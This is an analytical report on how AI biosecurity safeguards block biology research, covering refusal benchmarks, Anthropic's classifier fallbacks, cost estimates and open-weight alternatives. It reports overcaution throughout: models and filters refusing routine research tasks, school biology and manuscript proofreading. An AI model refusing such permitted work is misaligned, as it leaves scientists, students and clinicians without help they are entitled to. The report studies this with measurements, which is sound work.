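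Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot separate beneficial from harmful work on subjects such as toxins. It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes that check who the user is. Weber also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers. These checks would provide some of the context Koblentz considers necessary, but would exclude legitimate scientists in countries that a company doesn't serve.

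### Knowledge, troubleshooting or design tools?

Experts also disagree about which kind of AI help is most worrying, and each answer would lead to restrictions on a different group of researchers.

Some people are most concerned about knowledge. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, thinks companies should withhold a wider range of biological information from everyone except approved users, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* supports part of this view by disputing the idea that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through experience and find hard to write down. Its evidence includes conversations with three models from 2024 and the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex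 chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

That case shows that written instructions can be enough for some difficult projects, but an explosive is a poor guide to working with living organisms. If knowledge is nevertheless the main danger, restrictions have to cover whole subjects. They would affect virologists and toxicologists most, along with students, clinicians and public health workers who ask about the same pathogens. Restricting facts that anyone can find in a textbook would bring the least benefit.

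Others focus on troubleshooting, because a person who has the instructions may still fail in the lab. To test whether a model could help, developers use questions like those in the Virology Capabilities Test, which are meant to be impossible to answer with an internet search, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. OpenAI limits the laboratory help its public models give, which fits this view.

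Restrictions on troubleshooting mainly affect people who do wet-lab work with pathogens or toxins. Computational biologists and most students would lose little. The evidence that current models give beginners dangerous practical help is still limited, partly because the largest trial found no significant benefit on its core laboratory tasks and used models from mid-2025.

A third group worries most about biological design tools. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is more concerned about models trained on biological data such as DNA than about ordinary chatbots, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Some developers have left virus data out of training, but other people can add it later if it is freely available. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have access to such data but doesn't want it posted anonymously online.

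This concern extends to language models through agents. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that coding agents can modify and create biological models as well as use them, and recommends identity checks for access to powerful dual-use models. On this view, protein designers, drug chemists and computational biologists would face most of the restrictions, while a clinician or a student with a failed PCR could get help freely. Restricting only agents would have little effect on specialists who run biological models themselves.

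Part of the disagreement is about who the attacker is. Knowledge and troubleshooting help beginners most, because they lack both. Design tools could also help experts create something new, which the Frontier Model Forum calls raising the ceiling of harm. Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to keep beginners from making known weapons, which probably explains why they let most of the venom and toxin work through.

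The Belfer Center places the risk in the combination of technologies. If an attacker needed all three kinds of help, the chance of success would be roughly:

chance of success = chance of having the knowledge × chance of solving the practical problems × chance of getting a working design

Halving any one of these would halve the total, so a developer could restrict whichever kind of help the fewest legitimate scientists need. This works only if every step is necessary and the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. An attacker who copies a known pathogen doesn't need a new design, so restricting design tools alone would burden thousands of drug and protein designers without stopping that attacker.

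## How often do safeguards block legitimate work?

Most language models answer nearly every harmless question about general biology, but safeguards interrupt agents far more often when the work involves pathogens or toxins. In one 2026 benchmark, most models answered at least 98% of harmless single questions. In another, the strictest agent refused 74% of routine research tasks. Anthropic's models refused the most in both. The company blocked almost all biology on Claude Fable 5 at launch. In August 2026, it relaxed the limits for everyday questions but not for most professional research.

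### Whole research tasks: BioSecBench-Refusal

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often safeguards interrupt AI agents doing research. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks, most of which come with data files to analyse. Of these, 61 are routine tasks based on published papers, and 46 are fictional requests that look ordinary but hide a hazard in the data.

One routine task is a request for short proteins that would bind to a toxin in cobra venom, which resembles work on antivenoms. One of the hazardous tasks is a request for help producing a protein from an attached sequence file, with no mention that the protein is a toxin. A filter that reacts to the word "toxin" would block the routine task and miss the hazardous one.

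The researchers tested 16 configurations, each combining a language model with software that lets it open files and run programs. They used four models from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and ran some of them with two kinds of software. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for a total of 5,136 attempts.

The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, and the gap was wider for organisms that laboratories handle with stricter precautions. With only 61 routine tasks, a refusal rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points. About a tenth of attempts produced no usable result. The researchers counted these as not blocked, so the true rates may be slightly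 higher.

Developers' filters caused most refusals, blocking tasks before the model had reasoned about them. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%.

Configurations that refused routine tasks more often also refused hazardous ones more often, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because a stricter limit would increase both kinds of refusal even with an accurate filter. The configurations also refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which is stronger evidence because filters that detected danger would refuse the hazardous tasks more often.

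However, the specialists designed the tasks so that hazardous requests would be hard to tell from routine ones. They kept obvious warning terms out of the hazardous requests, while many of the routine ones contain words such as "pathogen". Filters would probably catch a careless attacker more often than these results suggest.

In a second version of the test, agents judged whether each task should be refused, rather than carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% in the first version. But GPT-5.5 also refused more routine tasks. In one configuration, the model itself refused 20% of them, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. These results are preliminary because the filters let so few requests through.

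The team had some reason to expect too many refusals. Co-author Patrick Boyle said that "my daily experience is one of frustration" when using AI for bioengineering, according to *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary by LatchBio, the software company that helped create the test. That view could have influenced which tasks the team chose, although they had to link each routine task to a published study.

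### Single questions: BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested single questions instead of whole tasks. The researchers work at SecureBio, which also tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, divided into three risk groups.

| Group | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The most dangerous knowledge | Almost nobody |
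| Biomedical DURC (dual use research of concern) | 149 | Dual-use research on pathogens and toxins | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers, with no tools or follow-up questions. Three smaller language models voted on whether each reply contained what the user asked for. A partial answer with warnings counted as an answer, but generic information counted as a refusal.

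Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and many scored at or near 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, at 76.3%, though SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lowest score at 75%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and several other Claude models answered between 86% and 90%. The later *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives similar results. The open-weight model Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts, and the 12 models compared with it answered 97.7% to 100%.

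Results on the two restricted groups varied much more. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of those prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused only 5.6%.

Most of the harmless questions that the strictest models refused were close to a dangerous subject. Ten of the 24 harmless topics, or 60 of the 144 harmless prompts, are of this kind. Examples include which forms of cell death viral infections usually cause and how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 harmless prompts. If all 34 were among these 60, it would have refused 57% of them and none of the rest. An average over all of biology can therefore hide a high refusal rate for people who study infectious disease.

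Other developers' models mainly refused practical requests, while Anthropic's more often refused conceptual questions as well. This could affect students and teachers who aren't planning any laboratory work.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "harmless". BioTIER treats refusal as correct for all 149 dual-use prompts because it assumes an ordinary user. But a virologist might need answers to many of them, such as a request for help with an experiment on how a virus changes as it grows. BioSecBench-Refusal instead counts a task as routine if it resembles published research.

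The choice makes a large difference to the results. Sonnet 4.6 answered 3.6% of the 398 restricted prompts, or about 14. Even if all 14 were dual-use, it must have refused at least 135 of the 149 dual-use prompts. Its rate of wrongful refusals depends on whether those count as legitimate:

34 / 144 ≈ 24% (harmless prompts only)

(34 + 135) / (144 + 149) ≈ 58% (harmless and dual-use prompts)

The second figure is based on the assumption that every dual-use question comes from a legitimate scientist, which is the most generous view of the users. It falls well within BioSecBench-Refusal's range of 7% to 74%. Neither definition is entirely right, because scientists and attackers can make the same dual-use request. Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that developers may reasonably set different limits.

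Whole tasks also give a safeguard more chances to act. If it stops a share p of steps, and a task has n steps, the chance of at least one interruption is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2% and 20 steps, this comes to about 33%, so a model that answers 98% of single questions could fail to finish a third of 20-step tasks. This estimate assumes the steps are independent. In practice, one file that mentions a virus might trigger the filter every time the agent opens it, while a task about yeast might never trigger it.

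BioSecBench-Refusal and BioTIER also cover different subjects. Many of BioSecBench-Refusal's routine tasks involve pathogens, toxins or the immune system, while more than half of BioTIER's harmless prompts cover topics such as cell biology and genetics, which rarely trigger a filter.

Both benchmarks count refusals by filters as well as by models, but an agent that reads data files, protocols and papers takes in more text that could trigger a filter. A change at Google suggests how filters can block legitimate work unnoticed. Between May and July 2026, the share of BioTIER's restricted prompts that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and by July almost all of its refusals came from a filter. Its score on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that better safety need not reduce usefulness, which seems true for general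 questions. But the new refusals were spread across both restricted groups, so some of them blocked questions that the researchers themselves think verified scientists should be able to ask.

*RefusalBench* (2026) separates the effect of the subject from that of the task. It contains 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set request the same task for targets with different levels of risk, so if a model helps with the harmless target but not with the toxin, the target explains the difference.

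Results also go out of date quickly. In the same two months, GPT-5.5 went from refusing 67.2% of BioTIER's restricted prompts to refusing 52.3%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 went from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Neither benchmark included Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. At first, its classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

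Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it began blocking more because it was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky biological research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. They outperformed specialised protein models without specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

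Anthropic decided separately to make the block broad. It knew this would stop many harmless requests, but refining the classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. The broad block let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all subjects. If 3% of sessions concerned biology, for example, the safeguards could have triggered in every one of them and the overall figure could still have been below 5%.

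*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an individual's test from that time, gives a better idea of what biology users experienced. It tested the model on 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 in each |

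One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8, an older model, answered all 120 questions, including those on virology, so a user whose request went to it would still have received an answer. But the test ran in Claude Code, where each block appeared as an error.

The test also suggests that the classifier was stricter on school biology than on virology, but the samples were small, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as 15 against 11 about 10% of the time. The results support Anthropic's description of a very broad block, although nearly half of the medical questions got through.

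*'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained of harmless requests triggering the safeguards, and that some sessions stopped partway through a task.

### What changed in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates allowed requests from restricted ones, and described harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, and checked that the classifier still caught harmful and dual-use requests.

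In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. In the Fable 5.1 announcement, Anthropic makes a narrower claim, that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower claim is more useful to a working scientist because it doesn't imply that professional research became 85% easier.

Fallbacks on all subjects together reportedly fell by 67% on Claude.ai and 17% in Claude Code. The main text of the August announcement gives only the 85%, so these two figures are less certain. If they are right, they show how large a share of fallbacks biology had caused. Assume that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on both products and that fallbacks on other subjects didn't change. Then:

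biology's share before the update = fall in all fallbacks / fall in biology fallbacks

Claude.ai: 0.67 / 0.85 ≈ 79%

Claude Code: 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%

Biology would therefore have caused about 80% of fallbacks on Claude.ai but only about 20% in Claude Code. That difference is plausible, because programmers are more likely to trigger the cybersecurity classifier. After the update, biology's share would be about 36% on Claude.ai and 4% in Claude Code.

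The result depends on the assumed drop in biology fallbacks. If they had fallen by only 50% in Claude Code, they would originally have made up 34% of fallbacks there. The range of possible drops is narrower on Claude.ai. Biology can't have caused more than 100% of fallbacks there, so its fallbacks must have fallen by at least 67% if nothing else changed.

The update mainly helped clinicians and people who ask about symptoms, test results or coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The classifier also kept a safety margin, so it still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

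### The current models

Anthropic still restricts professional biology on Fable 5.2 and lists drug design among the affected subjects. It says that, as of September 2026, biology is one of the categories in which its classifiers have the lowest false positive rates. However, it doesn't publish those rates, and its definition of a false positive excludes legitimate questions about dual-use subjects.

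The limits have also spread to a cheaper line of models. Claude Opus 5 has no biology fallback, but Opus 5.5 does, because Anthropic judged it more capable in biology and gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. A toxicologist who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 might therefore trigger safeguards more often. Opus 5 can still refuse the requests that fall back to it, because its biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8, which was among the strictest models in BioTIER.

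The most recent measurement for OpenAI is still SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model refused 4.7% of harmless requests. Complaints on the company's user forum suggest that the blocks affect ordinary work. In the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan says the system blocked a question about whether acidity inside cells changes during a viral infection. Another user could not get the system to proofread a finished manuscript. A diabetes researcher reports that Astra pauses for an extra check on every turn and occasionally blocks a harmless request. Nobody can calculate a rate from these posts, because users whose requests go through have little reason to post.

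Less is known about Google's current models. Both benchmarks came out before Gemini 4, and the change to Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that results for an older model can become outdated within weeks. SecureBio plans to keep updating a public tracker of BioTIER results as new models appear.

### Researchers' own tests

Some scientists have published side-by-side comparisons of AI models, which show how much the answer can depend on the model. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick (September 2026), describes one. In clinical metagenomics, laboratories sequence all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find a pathogen. Most of that material is human, so they try to remove the human part first. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked how one removal method works and why it needs a lot of salt.

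Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models searched the literature and wrote reports, which Quick graded. Opus 5 scored 75%, and the open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, depending partly on their effort settings. The grades are one expert's judgement of reports on a single question, and the post doesn't mention hiding the models' names from him.

The two researchers used Claude through third-party software, where fallbacks to another model are not automatic. In Anthropic's apps, the question would probably have gone to Opus 5, which answered it well. The researchers also found the safeguards inconsistent. In the same week, a Claude Opus model refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

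A vaccine researcher had a similar experience after the Nigerian government called for work on Lassa fever, a viral disease that has resurged in the country. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek how the genetic diversity of local strains should guide vaccine design. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped design the vaccine components, which the researcher plans to test in the laboratory. The account doesn't include the exact prompts or model versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison. But the account fits BioTIER's results, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 answered about 94% of the restricted prompts.

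## What does blocking cost research, and how can the cost be estimated?

On plausible assumptions, an ecologist loses a few minutes a month to safeguards and a virologist loses several hours. Nobody seems to have published a measured total. An estimate needs three numbers for each kind of task: how many requests researchers make, what share of them the safeguards block, and how much a researcher loses each time. The last is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the researcher can use instead.

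### The formula

For each kind of task:

cost = number of requests × share blocked × value lost per block

The total loss is the sum of the losses on each blocked task. Each loss is the gap in value between what the blocked model would have provided and the researcher's next best option. A weaker model may be nearly as good for a summary but much worse for a long analysis. An open-weight model may answer the question but take an afternoon to set up, and a colleague who knows the answer may be away for a few days. A verified-access programme, which relaxes the safeguards for approved users, can remove the block if the institution qualifies. If the researcher gives up, the whole value of the task is lost.

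Scores that Anthropic published with Fable 5.1 give a rough idea of what a fallback costs. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks for agents, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5, which takes over its flagged biology requests, scored 29.0%. Suppose a person needs two hours to do a task by hand whenever the model fails:

(0.526 − 0.290) × 120 ≈ 28 minutes

Researchers would then lose an average of 28 minutes per fallback. The gap between the models has a margin of error of about ±11 points, and the calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure.

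The earlier Fable 5 scored 24.7% on this test, no better than Opus 5, so falling back to Opus 5 would not have lowered the score on average. The gap opened when Anthropic improved Fable and kept the same fallback model. Both Fable scores may be too low, because Anthropic left the safeguards on and Opus 5 finished any biology tasks they flagged. Still, the comparison shows how a block can come to cause a larger drop in performance even when the classifier stays the same.

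### A virology institute and an ecology department

This table covers two hypothetical groups of 100 researchers. Every input is an assumption, and only the hours lost are calculated. The shares blocked are guesses within the wide range that benchmarks have measured.

| Task | Minutes lost per block | Virology: requests a month | Virology: share blocked | Virology: hours lost | Ecology: requests a month | Ecology: share blocked | Ecology: hours lost |
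|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and literature | 3 | 6,000 | 5% | 15 | 6,000 | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 15 | 2,000 | 30% | 150 | 500 | 1% | 1.25 |
| Data analysis by an agent | 60 | 500 | 40% | 200 | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Protein design | 480 | 50 | 60% | 240 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | | 8,550 | | 605 | 7,000 | | about 12 |

Each virologist loses about six hours per month, and each ecologist about seven minutes. If the ecologists' requests were blocked as often as the virologists', the ecologists would together lose about 250 hours per month, 21 times as much as in the table. The virologists together lose 605 hours, and the remaining difference comes from their heavier use of laboratory help and protein design.

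Protein design makes up less than 1% of the virologists' requests but 40% of the hours they lose to blocking. A developer that reports only the percentage of requests blocked would miss much of this loss. The lost hours don't necessarily delay results by the same amount, because experiments may be the slowest part of a project.

### Which input matters most?

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the estimated cost, so the input with the widest range of plausible values adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. An institute can count its own requests fairly well. The share blocked is less certain, since the agents in BioSecBench-Refusal refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks, roughly a tenfold range.

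The value lost varies even more. The virologists have 1,130 blocked requests a month. If a good substitute cut the loss to three minutes per request, the monthly total would fall from 605 hours to 57. If they instead abandoned the 30 blocked design tasks, and each would have been worth two weeks' work, the total would rise to 2,765 hours. The total can therefore vary almost fiftyfold with the same requests and classifier.

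Researchers could narrow this range with an experiment. They would collect harmless requests that a safeguard had blocked and randomly assign scientists to finish each task with either the unrestricted model or their usual substitute. The difference in time and quality would be the value lost.

### How verified access changes the estimate

Verified access lowers the share blocked for the people it covers. The remaining cost is:

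remaining cost = original cost × (1 − share of researchers covered × share of their blocks removed)

If a programme covered 80% of the virologists and removed 90% of the blocks those virologists face, the group's loss would fall from 605 hours a month to about 169. If applying took 40 hours of staff time, the virologists would recover that time within three days of approval. The ecologists would need nearly five months, so they might reasonably not apply. The virologists would lose about 1,800 hours during a three-month wait for a decision.

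For many institutions the share covered is zero. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology, but when Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could access the most capable version. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. Teran reports that OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind through a trusted-access programme, with early partners including Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route for select institutions with service agreements, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". A small university without such an agreement would have to use its next best option.

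### Costs outside the formula

An agent that stops partway through a job can waste the work it has already done. Falling back to a weaker model avoids this but can distort the results. Suppose the student surveying hospital wastewater asks an agent to identify resistance genes in samples from two wards, and names of dangerous bacteria in the infectious disease ward's files trigger the fallback. The weaker model then analyses that ward's samples, while the stronger one analyses the other ward's. If the weaker model misses more genes, the infectious disease ward will seem to have less resistance than it does. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) recommends that researchers record the exact model, the time and any fallback, which would at least let the student find the problem.

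Unpredictable blocking wastes additional time. SecureBio found that models' refusal scores changed from one day to the next, so a workflow that a laboratory tested in May might fail in July. A researcher who knows that a model always refuses a task can go straight to an alternative, but if the model refuses half the time, the researcher has to try it first. If an attempt takes 20 minutes, this wastes 10 minutes on average.

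Blocking may also lead researchers to stop asking. If half the virologists gave up on language models, the formula's estimate of the institute's cost would fall by half, although the virologists would be no better off. A student might also study a plant virus instead of a human one to avoid being blocked, and no record of blocked requests would show it. A developer could look for this effect by comparing virology requests before and after a new safeguard, using subjects the safeguard doesn't affect as a control.

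Some useful tools may never be built. Several of the experts Teran interviewed had noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to biological tools. Teran suggests this may reflect caution at Anthropic and OpenAI. The formula includes only requests to existing products, so it counts this loss as zero.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose one biology request in a million is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones. The number of harmless requests stopped for each malicious one is:

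0.01 × 999,999 / 0.95 ≈ 10,500

A higher catch rate barely helps, because even a classifier that caught every malicious request would block 10,000 harmless requests for each malicious one. Reducing false flags helps much more. If a second, slower classifier checked the flagged requests, cleared 90% of the harmless ones and kept 95% of the malicious ones, the ratio would fall to about 1,100 harmless requests blocked for each malicious one.

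The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. In September, Anthropic described five cases of worrying research, which Gounder analysed, but they don't provide a real rate because nobody has shown that the users meant harm and Anthropic did not say how many biology requests it received.

A ratio of 10,500 to one sounds absurd, but it doesn't show that the classifier is a mistake. It counts a student's lost quarter of an hour and a step towards a pandemic as one request each. A fairer test compares the total cost of the harmless blocks with the expected harm that one correct block prevents. If each harmless block costs $20 on average, 10,500 of them cost $210,000. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage. The classifier is then worth its cost if the chance that a malicious request would have led to an attack, had it got through, is greater than:

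210,000 / 10,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 48,000

For a pandemic that did a thousand times more damage, the threshold would be about one in 48 million. Nobody knows the real chance, and it could well be below either figure, since most people with bad intentions would fail in the laboratory. The comparison also assumes that blocking any harmless request is equally harmful, when a few virologists may bear most of the burden. Still, it shows why people who agree about the classifier's error rates can disagree about whether to use it.

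### How open-weight models change both sides

Blocked scientists and attackers can both switch to open-weight models. As those models improve, safeguards therefore do less harm to research and provide less protection.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the day when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

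Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private benchmarks may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions or train on them by accident. All of these estimates are for general ability, and the gap in biology could be different.

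An open-weight model can help a blocked biologist if it is better than the fallback model, even if it is worse than the best closed one. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another general index, compared with 53 for Fable 5.1 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and costs half as much to use as Opus 5.5. Opus 5, which answers flagged biology requests, scored below Fable 5.1 on every benchmark in Anthropic's comparison. Kimi may therefore be better than Opus 5, at least for general work. For the virology institute, that would bring the time lost to blocking closer to the low estimate of 57 hours, if its rules allow staff to use Kimi.

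The same substitution weakens the case for blocking. SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. Each open-weight model it tested refused fewer than half of the restricted prompts. In August, Anthropic justified its limits partly by saying that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Kimi is now ahead of Fable 5 by Raschka's measure. If Kimi is as good at biology as its general scores suggest, an attacker can download much of what Anthropic was trying to withhold.

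Safeguards now protect only the lead that the newest closed models have. That lead may be worth protecting, because each new model could be the first to give an attacker some crucial kind of help, and a delay of several months gives governments and DNA suppliers time to prepare.

In the base-rate example, suppose open-weight models cut the cost of blocking a harmless request from $20 to $5, but nine out of ten blocked attackers get equivalent help elsewhere. The cost falls to a quarter and the benefit to a tenth, so the threshold rises from one in 48,000 to about one in 19,000. Blocking becomes harder to justify if attackers can switch models more easily than scientists. Scientists may be slower to switch because employers restrict which models they use. Beginners with bad intentions may also struggle to switch, because they are less able to spot a weaker model's mistakes.

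Blocking also reduces safety when it drives scientists away. A developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, so it would no longer see some of the dual-use research it most wants to understand.

### Is the cost justified?

Anthropic's argument for caution predates Fable. In a later post, Anthropic explains that it added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. With Fable 5, it chose to launch with a broad block rather than delay the release. Biologists lost nothing from the block compared with a delay, since they would not have had the model either way.

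This is a good argument for the broad block at launch, but only for as long as a delay would have lasted. Anthropic has since retrained the classifier and kept the limits on professional biology. Its discounted plan for scientists, announced in late August, also restricted biologists and chemists to Opus models, "for now" according to Anthropic. The remaining limits have to be justified by the danger itself.

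SecureBio calls the trade-off between refusing too much and too little "real but bounded". The wrongful refusals in its BioTIER test clustered near dangerous subjects, so it thinks developers can solve much of the problem by defining the boundary better. In the formula, the share blocked is close to zero for most of biology, which fits the ecology department. This is less reassuring for the virologists, who work near the boundary every day, and BioTIER doesn't penalize refusals of dual-use questions. A clearer boundary would help a virologist whose harmless questions get blocked, but not one whose legitimate work falls on the restricted side.

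An anonymous biologist argues in a guest post published by Cremieux that all technology is dual use, so anyone who says that AI in biology is unusually dangerous has to prove it. The biologist says that private companies mostly build products to meet customers' needs and that, judging by history, such products seldom need limits in advance. The post adds that AI and biology advance gradually, which leaves time to respond to real problems. It mainly criticizes government regulation, but it also criticizes Fable 5's safeguards. Marrogi (2026), in *America Can't Afford AI Biosecurity Theater*, likewise argues that the way AI companies are promoting biosecurity laws harms the biotechnology industry.

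The demand for evidence is reasonable, especially since the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit for beginners on its core tasks. But a history of mostly safe products is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, because a technology with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would usually go its first decade without one. Even if progress is gradual, the first clear evidence of danger could be an outbreak.

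The author also says that, because of Chinese models, regulation would delay access to the best capabilities by less than a year. If that is right, both the damage and the benefit of regulation would be limited. A biologist would get equivalent help within a year, though that is a long time for a PhD student or during an epidemic.

The Belfer Center sees security risks both in weak rules, which could permit a catastrophe, and in excessive ones, which could slow biomedical innovation. This makes the harms and benefits of blocking harder to compare, because a block that delays a vaccine or diagnostic test may lead to deaths in the next outbreak, whether the outbreak is natural or caused by people. The hours in the table don't account for those deaths, which could be the largest loss from blocking work at the virology institute.

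The guest post's strongest complaint may be about secrecy. Anthropic cites tests of dangerous capabilities to justify its safeguards, but outside biologists can't see the questions, the model's answers or how Anthropic grades them. Publishing all of this could help an attacker and would let future models train on the questions. Anthropic could instead let sceptical biologists examine the tests in confidence and publish their conclusions.
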